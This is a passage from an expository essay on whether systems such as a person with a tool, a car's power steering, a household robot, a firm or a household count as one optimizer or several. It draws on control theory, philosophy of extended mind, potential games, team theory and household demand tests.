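A fixed penalty for each variable wouldn't help here. If the penalty is less than one bit, both rooms together still score higher than one room, and if it is more, neither scores above zero. A penalty that grows with the square of the number of variables can work. If it is 0.25 bits times the square, one room scores 1 and the two together score 0. But if it is 0.1 bits times the square, one room scores 1.6 and the two together score 2.4, so the number of individuals depends on the penalty chosen.

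*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter definition. A group of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if any addition makes the prediction worse. Raw A* can't meet the second requirement because it never falls when something is added, so the definition needs a different score. There are also many possible boundaries to search. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide a system from its environment, which is 14 for the four variables in the table and more than a million for twenty.

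### One learner, two guarantees

Where we draw the boundary can also change how well an optimizer appears to be doing. Jiang (2019, *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*) considers a program that learns to play video games and shrinks each screen image before estimating the value of its moves. We can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of its environment, and the program runs the same way in both cases.

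The optimal value function, Q*(s, a), changes with the boundary. It is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards counting for less. If the shrinking belongs to the program, the states are full images, and Q* can assign different values to two images that look the same once shrunk. If the shrinking belongs to the environment, the program receives only the shrunken image, and Q* assigns it a single value.

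Jiang reduces the problem to a learner with one available action and one candidate function, which always predicts a reward of 0.5. Under one boundary there are two equally likely situations, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. Under the other there is a single situation that gives 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. The learner can't tell the two cases apart, because its only candidate function makes the same prediction in both.

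A standard analysis guarantees that the learner will earn at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

Here v* is the average reward of the best policy, which is 0.5 under both boundaries. C depends on how well the data cover the available actions, and equals 1 because there is only one action. The fitting error, ε, is zero with enough data. The last term, ε_approx, is the mean squared difference between Q* and the closest candidate function.

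If the description has one situation, Q* is 0.5, the candidate matches it exactly, and the guaranteed value is 0.5. If it has two, Q* is 1 in one and 0 in the other. The candidate is off by 0.5 in both, so ε_approx is 0.25 and the guaranteed value is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. Rewards are never negative, so this second guarantee is worthless. But the learner does the same thing and earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions.

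Jiang's remedy is an analysis that refers to situations and actions only through the values that the candidate functions assign to them, averaged over data that arise naturally. Those values are the same numbers wherever we draw the boundary. Instead of requiring a candidate that is right in every situation, Jiang requires one, f*, that meets two conditions:

1. Its average prediction equals the average reward, whichever of the candidates' recommended policies the learner follows.
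2. Any other candidate's expected squared error exceeds that of f* by exactly the mean squared difference between the two candidates' predictions.

The second condition ensures that minimizing squared error leads to f*. Suppose two situations always yield 0.5. One candidate predicts 1 for the first situation and 0 for the second, while another predicts 0.6 for both. The first candidate's predictions have the right average, but its squared error is 0.25 in each situation, compared with 0.01 for the other candidate, so the learner picks the other candidate.

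When both conditions hold, and the data cover the candidates' policies well enough, the learner earns at least v(f*) − 2√(Cε), where v(f*) is what following f* would earn. In the minimal example, the constant prediction of 0.5 meets both conditions under either boundary, so the guaranteed value is 0.5 in both cases. Jiang proves a similar result for fitted Q-iteration, a method for learning sequences of decisions.

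The average reward of a fixed policy, measured from the usual starting conditions, doesn't depend on the boundary either, since we can estimate it by running the policy and recording its rewards. But the optimal policy does depend on the boundary. For example, a game might end with two buttons, only one of which gives a reward. The player's earlier moves determine p, the chance that the left button gives the reward, which is always at least one half. A player who can't see which button gives the reward should use the earlier moves to raise p and then press left, but a player who can see it always wins and so has no reason to raise p.

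The two players face the same game, but raising p helps only the player whose boundary excludes the information about the buttons. Jiang uses a similar case to show that demonstrations by an optimal player who sees more can be useless to a learner who sees less. Jiang still doesn't recommend abandoning analyses that depend on the boundary, because their stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

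## Is a person with a tool one optimizer or two?

The physicist Niels Bohr liked the example of a person feeling her way through a dark room with a stick. If she grips it firmly, the stick works as part of her arm and she feels the floor at its tip, but if she holds it loosely, she feels the stick itself as a separate object. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* to argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame.

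Under one definition, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to that goal. Applying each condition requires a choice. For a person using a stick, the boundary can run through her hand or across the tip of the stick. The source of an action depends on which causal variables the modeller includes. Attributing a goal requires a principle that rules out trivial candidates, since otherwise a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. Whether something adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

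Abel and colleagues grant that the choice of boundary may differ in kind from the other three choices, because it determines which system we are asking about. The person and the person with her stick are different systems, so a difference between them is not by itself a flip. A flip requires asking the same question about the same pair, such as whether the person and the stick are separate optimizers.

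In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), the anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked whether a blind man with a stick begins at the handle, at the tip, or halfway along the stick. Bateson thought that explaining how the man walks requires the whole loop from street to stick to man and back, and that a boundary across the stick would cut this loop. Explaining how the man eats lunch does not require the stick. Bateson's argument is a good reason not to draw the boundary at the handle, but the loop also includes the street, which few people would count as part of the walker.

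### A motor that follows the driver's hands

A stick has no target of its own, but power steering does. In a simplified version, a motor compares the angle w of a car's front wheels with the angle h that the driver's hands ask for, and closes the gap at the rate

dw/dt = 20(h − w),

with time in seconds. If a rut knocks the wheels five degrees off while the hands stay still, less than two degrees of error remain after a twentieth of a second, and about 0.03 degrees after a quarter of a second. A driver needs roughly a fifth of a second to react, so the motor has nearly finished before she begins.

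Her own loop is slower. Suppose that each degree of wheel angle turns the car by one degree a second, and that she watches the heading error e and asks for h = −e. If a rigid shaft joined her hands to the wheels, w would equal h, and a ten-degree error would shrink to 3.7 degrees in a second. With the motor in between,

d²e/dt² + 20 de/dt + 20e = 0,

which has a slow rate of 1.06 per second and a fast one of 18.9. If the wheels start straight, the error again shrinks to 3.7 degrees in a second, and the two curves never differ by more than about 0.4 degrees.

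Someone who records the car once a second therefore can't easily tell the motor from a passive shaft. If the hands are still, only two billionths of any deviation in the wheel angle remains at the next reading, so earlier wheel angles have almost no effect on later ones. If someone instead records every hundredth of a second for a quarter of a second, the wheels keep 82 percent of a deviation from one reading to the next. The hands hardly move in that time, so h looks like the setting on a thermostat's dial, and on this time scale the motor is a regulator with its own set point.

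The objective test's verdict changes for the same reason. On the motor's time scale, h is constant, so the motor lowers (w − h)² and the driver lowers e². The combined objective is just the sum of these terms, so the test counts two optimizers. On the driver's time scale, w practically equals h, so the first term vanishes. Only the driver's objective remains, and the test counts one optimizer.

The influence test's verdict depends on the time scale only for an observer who doesn't intervene. If someone jerks the steering wheel during that quarter of a second, the front wheels follow, so an intervention reveals the link between hands and motor on either time scale. The adaptation test gives the same verdict on both. If a mechanic reverses the sensor on the steering wheel, the driver can learn to turn left to go right. If the mechanic reverses the motor, it pushes the wheels away from their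 target until they hit the stops, because it can't change its own rule. Like the thermostat that Kenton and colleagues describe, it adapts only through its designers.

Engineers have long put the user in the outer loop. *Control Theoretic Models of Pointing* (Müller, Oulasvirta and Murray-Smith, 2017) compares four models of how people move a mouse pointer to a target. All four come from manual control theory, which treats a person as the controller of a machine. One of them, McRuer's crossover model, uses a single formula for the person and machine together. This works because people adapt their behaviour to the machine, so the combination responds in roughly the same way whatever the machine is like. The formula therefore doesn't show how the work is divided between person and machine, much as the temperature record didn't show how it was divided between the two thermostats.

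### The verdicts

The third kind of tool is a household robot that watches its user to work out what she wants. She and the robot respond to each other, and both act to satisfy her. During one afternoon, the robot may answer one request with tea and another with coffee, but the rule that links requests to drinks stays fixed. That rule changes over months as the robot's makers retrain it. Abel and colleagues point out that whether a system counts as adaptive can depend on whether we count any change in its output or only a change in its rule. Our adaptation test requires a change in the rule.

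| Tool | Boundary and time scale | Influence test | Statistical test | Adaptation test | Objective test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick in use | Boundary at the hand, during a walk | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Stick on the floor | Boundary at the hand, during lunch | Separate | Separate | Joined | Joined |
| Power steering | Boundary between hands and motor, one-second steps | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
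| Power steering | Same boundary, hundredth-second steps for a quarter of a second, hands still | Separate | Separate | Joined | Separate |
| Robot | Training left outside, one afternoon | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Robot | Training counted as part of the robot, several months | Joined | Joined | Separate | Joined |

"Joined" under the adaptation test means only that the pair doesn't contain two adapters. In the first five rows, the person is the only adapter. The stick on the floor is separate from the man under two tests, but that doesn't make it an optimizer.

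### Does the tool become part of the mind?

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. They defended "active externalism", the view that things outside the body can be part of the mind when they play an active role in driving thought. In their main example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything useful in a notebook he always carries. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

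Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that whether something thinks depends on the processes inside it, and that interacting with a thinker cannot supply those processes. In a later abstract, reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012), Aizawa claims that defenders of extended cognition still underestimate how common the simplest form of the coupling-constitution fallacy is. Lassiter and Kagan (2013), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy*, spell out the disputed step from "x is coupled to y" to "x and y constitute z", and argue that the charge of fallacy fails.

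Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that coupling isn't supposed to make the pencil think, only to make it part of something that does. Neurons are parts of a thinking system, though nobody supposes that a single neuron thinks. This seems to me a fair answer to the joke, but the mathematician is also coupled to her chair, and Clark's reply leaves open which couplings are enough.

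Whether Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind, as Inga's memory does, also depends on how coarsely we describe memory. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, argues that such comparisons lead either to "cognitive bloat", where far too much counts as mind, or to a deadlock over how finely to describe what memory does. If we describe it only as storing an address and supplying it when needed, the notebook qualifies, and so might a telephone directory. If we also include how human memories fade and interfere with each other, the notebook no longer qualifies.

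Much of this dispute doesn't affect how we count optimizers. The philosopher Brie Gertler argues that it isn't merely verbal, because the boundary in question is the boundary of the self. But we can count the thermostats in a room even though they have no selves or beliefs. Otto walking to the museum with his notebook is one optimizer whether or not the notebook holds his beliefs, because the notebook doesn't steer anything towards a target by itself.

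Adams and Aizawa's warning carries over to the influence test. The mathematician and her pencil fail the test, so they don't count as separate processes, but this doesn't show that the pencil optimizes anything. Clark's answer carries over to wholes and parts, since a part of an optimizer needn't be an optimizer itself.

### A mouse that stops working properly

In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) looked for experimental evidence that a working tool and its user form one system. They based their prediction on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's observation that a carpenter hardly notices a hammer until something goes wrong with it.

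Six undergraduates played a video game in which a dot moved away from the mouse pointer. They had to herd it towards the centre of the screen while counting backwards aloud by threes. Each played six 60-second trials. Around the middle of every trial, the pointer jumped randomly around its correct position for three seconds, and then the mouse worked normally again.

Dotov and colleagues used a marker on the ring finger to record the hand's movements, then analysed the hand's sideways acceleration with detrended fluctuation analysis.

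1. Add up the readings into a running total.
2. Cut the total into blocks of n readings and fit a straight line to each block.
3. Calculate F(n), the root-mean-square distance of the total from these lines.
4. Repeat with other values of n and find the exponent α for which F(n) grows as n^α.

The exponent measures how long the movements stay correlated with earlier ones. It is 0.5 for white noise, whose values are uncorrelated, and 1 for pink (1/f) noise, whose correlations fade very slowly.

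α was significantly above 0.5 while the mouse worked, fell during the fault, and recovered afterwards. Dotov and colleagues had predicted that the pink-noise structure would disappear during the fault, but α stayed above 0.5 by a small, barely significant margin. They reconciled this with Heidegger's account by pointing out that the faulty mouse was still partly usable.

In a second experiment, 13 people played one trial each with a six-second fault. Dotov and colleagues excluded two who let the dot escape and two who never resumed counting. The other nine counted more slowly during the fault and then recovered, which suggests that the mouse took up some of their attention.

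The argument from α to a single system has two steps. The first is that pink noise is a sign of an interaction-dominant system, in which the parts keep changing one another's behaviour and none has a fixed job. The second is that an interaction-dominant hand and mouse are one cognitive system. In *The Over-Extended Mind?*, Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018) accept the general approach but call the dispute over the first step a fundamental challenge.

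The experimenters soon conceded that the first step was too quick, because systems made of parts with fixed jobs can also produce pink noise (Nie, Dotov and Chemero, 2011, *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*). They reanalysed the same data with a measure they considered more reliable, the spread of exponents needed to describe small and large fluctuations. A wider spread is supposed to indicate richer interaction.

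| Part of the trial | Mean spread |
|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.236 |
| Including the fault | 0.202 |
| After the fault | 0.199 |

The differences were statistically significant, with F(2, 10) = 4.22 and p < 0.05. But the spread didn't recover after the mouse started working again. If a narrow spread shows that a tool has become less integrated, the mouse stayed less integrated even then. Nie and colleagues hadn't expected this and suggest that the fault was demanding. They found no effect of trial number, which counts against fatigue building up across trials. It doesn't rule out that the spread narrows during every minute of play even without a fault, because the fault always came in the middle. Trials without a fault would have tested this.

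The fault also made the game harder, and harder tasks can change these measures without any change in how the tool is connected. In *Fast Hand Movements Unveil Multifractal Roots of Adaptation* (2021), the spread of exponents varied with the size of the area people had to search by eye. *Multifractal Nonlinearity in Behavior During a Computer Task with Increasing Difficulty* (2025) lists task difficulty as one factor affecting fractal measures of behaviour. An even simpler possibility is that the hand was correcting for the pointer's random jumps, which would make its movements more random and lower α towards 0.5.

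Later experiments have some of the same problems. Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*, used a stronger fault. Participants steered worse but remembered irrelevant features of the game better, and the movement measures again suggested that the tool was less integrated. Favela and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, found pink noise in the arm movements of people who used a rod or an electronic sensing device to judge whether they could fit through an opening. They read this as evidence that people readily form a single system with such tools.

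The second step is the larger problem for counting optimizers, because the exponent α describes the memory in one series of hand movements, and none of our four tests uses that. Two strangers playing on separate computers could both produce pink noise. By the influence test, hand and pointer were joined throughout the mouse experiment, most obviously during the fault, when the pointer's jumps changed what the hand did. Since the mouse never had a target, there was one optimizer before, during and after the fault. The experiments do support the claim that people control a tool and attend to it differently when it fails.

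### How a rake changes what a neuron responds to

Neuroscientists have found more direct evidence that using a tool changes how the brain represents the body. In a 1996 study, Atsushi Iriki, Michio Tanaka and Yoshiaki Iwamura trained macaques to pull in food with a rake. They recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex that responded both to touch on the hand and to objects seen near it. After a monkey had used the rake, some of these neurons also responded to objects seen along the rake's length. This effect disappeared a few minutes after the monkey stopped using the rake, even if the rake was still in its hand, and it did not occur when the monkey held the rake without using it.

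In a 2004 review, Angelo Maravita and Iriki connected these results with studies of people and interpreted them as changes in the body schema, the brain's working model of the body's position and reach. The monkey held the same rake in both conditions, so physical attachment can't explain the difference. As with Bateson's walker at lunch, the monkey's boundary depends on what the monkey is doing, but this boundary is in the monkey's nervous system rather than in an observer's description.

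That makes the tip of the rake a sensible place to put the boundary when predicting how a monkey will reach for food, but it doesn't make the rake an optimizer while the monkey uses it. A mouse pointer also may not work like a rake. Janczyk et al. (2013) point out that illusions of owning a virtual body weaken when a simple arrow replaces the body, and suggest that abstract extensions may behave differently from body-like ones.

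### A human and a robot with the same utility

The household robot, however, can pursue a goal. It and the user are playing the assistance game, in which the colouring rule identifies only one agent. Kenton and colleagues think this result is wrong and suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might fix the rule. An agent has sufficient recall if its decision rules don't depend on one another in a circle.

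The sufficient recall condition could separate the human from the robot. Suppose she wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability. She points left or right, and the robot brings a drink. Pointing left could mean tea or coffee. She always gets what she wants if both use the same convention, and never does if they use opposite ones, so the best rule for each depends on the other's rule. If one agent made both decisions, it would lack sufficient recall, so the condition would split it in two.

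The circle exists only because her preference is private. If the robot already knows that she wants tea, it can bring tea no matter where she points, and sufficient recall no longer gives a reason to count two agents. So the verdict can change when a modeller treats her preference as a known constant instead of a private variable.

Private information can also arise within a single person. Otto learns the museum's address in the morning, writes it down and forgets it. How he should write the note depends on how he will read it in the afternoon, and vice versa. This is the same circularity, so Otto would count as two agents under a repair based on sufficient recall.

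We can also tell the human and robot apart by changing the objective for only one of them. The original model doesn't allow this because they share one utility variable. Suppose we add a variable for the score that the robot's software calculates, and set it to copy the human's satisfaction. The human pursues her satisfaction for its own sake, while the robot responds to it only because it affects the score, and would stop if we cut that connection. In this larger model, the procedure gives the human and robot different colours, although both behave as before.

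Counting the human and the robot as one agent is therefore a mistake if we want to predict what they would do after a fault in the score. Suppose someone reprograms the robot's score to reward saving electricity. The robot stops boiling the kettle, and the human, who still wants tea, boils it herself. As long as the score tracks her satisfaction, though, we can predict what they do together by treating them as one optimizer of her satisfaction, so the colouring rule's answer is reasonable.

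The same experiment works on simpler tools. A stick has no target to reset, but if an engineer resets a car's power-steering motor to hold the wheels straight, the driver will pull against it at the next bend.

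## Is a firm one optimizer or many?

Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, imagined a visitor from Mars approaching the Earth with a telescope that shows social structures. Firms appear as solid green areas, with faint lines marking divisions and departments. Red lines between the green areas are market transactions, and pale blue lines connect bosses with workers. Simon expected the visitor to report large green areas joined by red lines, not a network of red lines joining green spots, and to be surprised that people call this a market economy. He thought the name mattered because it can affect the order in which we describe institutions, and that order can affect the theory. Conversable Economist's *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020) quotes the passage and adds that the view depends on where the telescope points, since about 60 percent of the world's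 workers, and around 90 percent in low-income countries, have informal jobs.

The economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) points out that a workman who moves from one department to another usually does so because someone ordered him to, not because relative prices changed. His answer is that using prices has costs, because people have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many such contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to obey directions within certain limits.

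Coase identifies a firm by its use of direction in place of prices, but admits that there is no sharp line, because there can be more or less direction. A department store's management can assign floor space to its sections, or the sections can bid for it. Shoppers might see the same store either way. The boundary can still have effects. A sales tax, for example, falls on a trade between two firms but not on the same transfer within one, so it encourages firms to grow.

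Coase's criterion concerns how people coordinate, not what they are trying to achieve. Under the influence test, a boss and her staff count as one optimizer because her orders change what they do. Two divisions may hardly affect each other over a day, so they could count as separate over that period. Under the adaptation test, any employee who would act differently if her own actions had different consequences counts as an optimizer. The objective test is harder to apply to a firm.

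### Two divisions in one market

In an invented example, two divisions of a firm make the same product at no cost. If they make q₁ and q₂ units, each unit sells for 12 − q₁ − q₂, so the first division earns

(12 − q₁ − q₂)q₁

and the second earns (12 − q₁ − q₂)q₂. Suppose each manager cares only about her own division's profit. The first does best when 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, and the second when 12 − q₁ − 2q₂ = 0. Both conditions hold only when each division makes 4 units. A single manager who wanted the highest total profit would make 6 units in all, because each extra unit lowers the price of every other unit, including those from the other division.

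The divisions don't maximize total profit, but their outputs do maximize another function:

P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

| How the firm decides | Output of each division | Price | Total profit | Value of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each division for itself | 4 | 4 | 32 | 48 |
| One profit maximizer, output split equally | 3 | 6 | 36 | 45 |

Total profit has the same formula as P, but with −2q₁q₂ in place of −q₁q₂. The product q₁q₂ is the revenue that each division loses because the other's output lowers the price. Total profit subtracts this loss twice, once for each division, while P subtracts it only once.

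P's last term involves both outputs, so P can't be split into a sum of objectives, one for each division. The two divisions therefore count as one optimizer if the objective test allows any short formula, but as two if it allows only objectives that the owners had before anyone looked at the outputs, such as total profit. As with the summed errors of the opposing thermostats, a formula can describe the pair's joint behaviour without being either member's objective.

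P also correctly predicts how the firm responds to a disturbance, while total profit does not. Suppose the first division's costs rise to 3 per unit, so we subtract 3q₁ from P. The new maximum is at outputs of 2 and 5. The two managers also settle on these outputs and together earn 29. A single profit maximizer would have closed the first division, made all 6 units in the second and still earned 36.

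But P no longer predicts the managers' outputs if they can make a binding agreement. In the original example, if both cut their output from 4 to 3, each earns 18 instead of 16. They would agree to this, although it lowers P from 48 to 45. P describes their choices only while they decide separately. This is a good reason to count two optimizers even when P fits every recorded output.

Someone who records only total output, Q, can make a different mistake and take the two competing divisions for one profit maximizer that underestimates how fast the price falls. When the two outputs are equal, P becomes (12 − 0.75Q)Q, which is the profit of a single firm whose price falls by 0.75 for each unit sold. The real price falls by 1.

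### Potential games

The two divisions are playing what Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, in a 1996 paper, called a potential game. Let uᵢ be the payoff of player i, sᵢ her own choice and s₋ᵢ everyone else's choices. A game has a potential function P if, whenever a player changes only her own choice from sᵢ to sᵢ′,

uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = P(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) − P(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

A player's gain from her own move is then always equal to the change in P. In a more general version, the two changes only have to be proportional, with a fixed positive weight wᵢ for each player. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, a set of lecture slides, writes each payoff in such a game as

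uᵢ = wᵢP + dᵢ(s₋ᵢ).

The second part, dᵢ, depends only on what the others do. For the first division, w₁ is 1 and d₁ is q₂² − 12q₂. Its manager can ignore d₁ because only the other manager can change it, and the other manager has no reason to care about it. The two managers can therefore maximize P and still leave both divisions worse off than they could be.

If each player has finitely many options, players who keep making improving moves one at a time must eventually stop, because every move raises P. They stop at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only her own choice. The players as a group therefore fit Flint's definition of an optimizing system, even if they each want something different.

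Not every game has a potential. For smooth payoffs with one number for each player to choose, the condition is that the cross-effects match:

∂²u₁/∂q₁∂q₂ = ∂²u₂/∂q₁∂q₂.

For the divisions, both sides are −1. In the weighted version, the two sides have to match only after we divide each by its player's weight. Nedich and Dasarathy (2024) extend the classical condition to players who each choose several numbers. They also give a condition that uses differences in cost instead of derivatives, from which they can construct the potential.

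We can test whether the divisions' gains are all changes in a single function by following a loop of moves and adding up the mover's gain at each step. Start with both divisions making 3 units. The first division raises its output to 4 and gains 2. The second does the same and gains 1. The first then returns to 3 and loses 1, and the second returns to 3 and loses 2. The gains sum to zero, as they must if there is such a function, since it returns to its starting value when both outputs do.

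Now suppose the marketing department wants to hold its event in the same month as the research department, to share the publicity, while research wants a month to itself. Both events are planned for May. Research moves to June, marketing follows, research moves back to May, and marketing follows again. Each move benefits the department that makes it, so a function that both departments were maximizing would have to rise four times and return to its starting value, which is impossible. Relabelling the months doesn't remove this cycle, so in this case no choice of labels turns the two departments into one optimizer.

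### Private objectives that serve a common one

A firm's owner has the reverse problem. She knows which common objective she wants and has to choose what to reward each division for. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) treats this as a design problem for any collective. A collective is a system whose parts each seem to pursue a private utility, together with a world utility G that rates the behaviour of the whole. The paper assumes nothing about how the parts work inside. The designer chooses how many parts there are and which variables each one controls.

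Wolpert calls a private utility g factored with respect to G if, with everything outside an agent's control held fixed, any change that raises g also raises G, and any change that lowers g also lowers G. In symbols, for any two states z′ and z″ that differ only in what the agent controls,

sgn[g(z′) − g(z″)] = sgn[G(z′) − G(z″)].

A division's own profit isn't factored with respect to total profit. If both divisions make 3 units and the first raises its output to 4, its own profit rises from 18 to 20, but total profit falls from 36 to 35.

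One remedy is to reward each division for total profit. Wolpert calls this the team-game approach and reports that other private utilities have achieved values of G up to orders of magnitude higher in many experiments. When there are many agents, it's hard for any one of them to see its own effect on the total. His "Wonderful Life" utility reduces this problem by subtracting what G would have been without the agent's contribution. For the first division this gives

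(12 − Q)Q − (12 − q₂)q₂ = (12 − q₁ − 2q₂)q₁,

which is its own profit minus q₁q₂, the loss it causes the other division. The subtracted part doesn't depend on q₁, so the new utility is factored. If both divisions use it, each does best when total output is 6, and the firm earns 36.

Factored utilities don't guarantee the best outcome. Wolpert notes that at a Nash equilibrium of such utilities, each agent maximizes G along its own variable, but a joint change might still raise G. Suppose two departments each choose between old and new software. The firm earns 5 if both use the old system, 10 if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ. Once both use the old system, neither can raise the firm's earnings by switching alone. The departments are therefore at a maximum of G if we treat their choices as two variables, but not if a committee makes both choices together.

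### Acting separately as a team

People can share an objective completely and still have to act separately, because each knows something the others don't. Team theory studies this case, and Marschak and Radner (1958) were developing it in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different variables and may act on different information. He places team theory between the theory of individual decisions and game theory.

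Suppose a firm has one van and two salespeople, Ana and Ben. Each morning, each of them learns whether their own customer wants a delivery, which happens half the time and independently for the two customers. A single booking of the van earns the firm 10. If both book it, the firm has to hire a courier at short notice and earns only 4 in total. With a and b equal to 1 for a booking and 0 for none, the firm earns

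10a + 10b − 16ab.

If both book the van whenever their customer wants it, the firm earns 10 on half of mornings and 4 on a quarter, an average of 6. If only Ana ever books it, the average is 5. So if they can't communicate, the better rule is for both to book. If they can phone each other, one of them can always give way, and the average rises to 7.5. Being able to phone is therefore worth up to 1.5 a morning to the firm.

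If Ana and Ben have no phone, Ana's booking doesn't affect Ben's and is statistically independent of it, so they are two processes by both the influence test and the statistical test. They are also two by the adaptation test, because either of them would stop booking if bookings began to lose money. But they are one by the objective test, because both want the firm's earnings to be as high as possible, and we can't split those earnings into a part for Ana and a part for Ben because of the term −16ab.

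Once Ana can phone Ben, what he does depends on what she tells him, and they never book on the same morning. They now count as one optimizer under the influence and statistical tests, although their shared objective hasn't changed. A lack of contact between two people is therefore weak evidence that they have different goals.

Shared beliefs matter as much as shared interests. If Ana thought both customers always wanted deliveries on the same days, she would expect the firm to earn more by letting only one of them book. She and Ben would then disagree about the best rule, even though they wanted the same thing for the firm.

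### Does a household spend like one person?

The best-developed test of whether a group acts as one optimizer or several comes from economists who study household spending. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Browning and Chiappori (1998) used Canadian household expenditure surveys to compare couples with people living alone. They asked whether a household's purchases fit a single utility function or, failing that, an efficient bargain, in which neither partner could be made better off without making the other worse off.

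A single utility function has to meet a symmetry condition. Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in purchases of good i when the price of good j rises by one unit and the household gets just enough extra income to afford what it bought before. If one function explains all the purchases, then

Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ.

For example, if a one-dollar rise in the price of coffee leads a household to buy 0.2 more packets of tea, a one-dollar rise in the price of tea should lead it to buy 0.2 more packets of coffee. The reason is much the same as in potential games, where separate responses can come from one function only if their cross-effects match.

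An efficient couple can be described by a weighted sum of the partners' utilities,

μu₁ + (1 − μ)u₂,

where the weight μ measures the first partner's bargaining power. If μ never changes, this is a single fixed function, and the couple passes the symmetry test however much the partners disagree. If μ depends on prices and incomes, a price rise has an additional effect, because it shifts the balance of power, and the shift changes what the couple buys. The condition becomes

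Sᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ + aᵢbⱼ,

where Σ is symmetric, aᵢ is the effect of a change in bargaining power on purchases of good i, and bⱼ is the effect of the price of good j on bargaining power. The added part has rank one, meaning that a single column of numbers and a single row of numbers generate the whole matrix. For a household with k decision-makers, its rank can be up to k − 1. The size of the departure from symmetry can therefore give a minimum number of decision-makers.

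Income pooling is a second test of the single utility function. It requires that spending depend on the household's total income and not on who earned it. Suppose one partner would spend three-quarters of any budget on food and the other would spend a quarter, both have logarithmic utilities, and μ is the first partner's share of earnings. If they earn 50 each, they spend 50 on food. If the first earns 70 and the second 30, they spend 60, although their total income is still 100.

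| Condition | People living alone | Couples |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Not rejected | Rejected |
| Income pooling | Not applicable | Rejected |
| Efficient bargain | Not applicable | Not rejected |

The result for people living alone makes the rejection for couples informative, because poor data or a badly chosen demand formula would probably have produced the asymmetry in both groups. Failing to reject the efficient bargain is weaker evidence, since a test can miss a violation. Some other households don't seem to reach efficient bargains. Christopher Udry found that farming families in Burkina Faso used less labour and other inputs on plots that women cultivated than on otherwise similar plots that men cultivated. If so, those families could have grown more by moving some of the inputs to the women's plots.

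### How grouping purchases changes the result

The number of goods on record can decide these tests before anyone collects the data. Suppose an economist groups all purchases into two goods, such as food and everything else. Doubling every price and the household's income changes nothing real, and spending has to add up to the budget. Together these facts imply that

S₁₁p₁ + S₁₂p₂ = 0 and S₁₁p₁ + S₂₁p₂ = 0,

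so S₁₂ and S₂₁ must be equal. Every household that spends its whole budget therefore passes the symmetry test, including a couple who are constantly fighting over money. They might still fail another requirement of a single utility function, such as buying less of a good when its price rises and extra income makes up for the rise. But the symmetry test can separate one optimizer from two only if the record has at least three goods. By a similar calculation, the rank-one condition can fail only with at least five, so with four or fewer it can't distinguish an efficient bargain from an inefficient one.

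Grouping weeks can also make two people look like one optimizer. Suppose the partners in the income example take turns shopping, with the same budget and prices every week. They spend three-quarters of the money on food one week and a quarter the next. No single function that has one best basket at those prices can explain both weeks. But over each fortnight they spend exactly half on food, whatever its price, so the fortnightly record perfectly fits a single optimizer with equal logarithmic weights on food and everything else.

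A finer record isn't always more reliable. Someone living alone who buys two weeks' worth of rice at a time will seem to want rice one week and not the next, and a weekly record might suggest two people taking turns. To avoid this mistake, the record would have to include how much rice is in the cupboard.

### Three employees and a vote

Firms can also decide by voting, and then the result can depend on which question people vote on. Suppose three employees agree to launch a product if and only if it works and there is demand for it.

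| Employee | Does it work? | Is there demand? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee votes consistently, but the majority contradicts itself by accepting both conditions for a launch and voting against launching. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting procedure can avoid it for linked questions like these if the procedure allows members any consistent combination of views, treats all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

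To be consistent, the firm has to give up one of these requirements. If employees vote on the two conditions and their answers determine the decision, the firm launches the product, but if they vote only on the launch, it doesn't, even though their opinions are the same in both cases.

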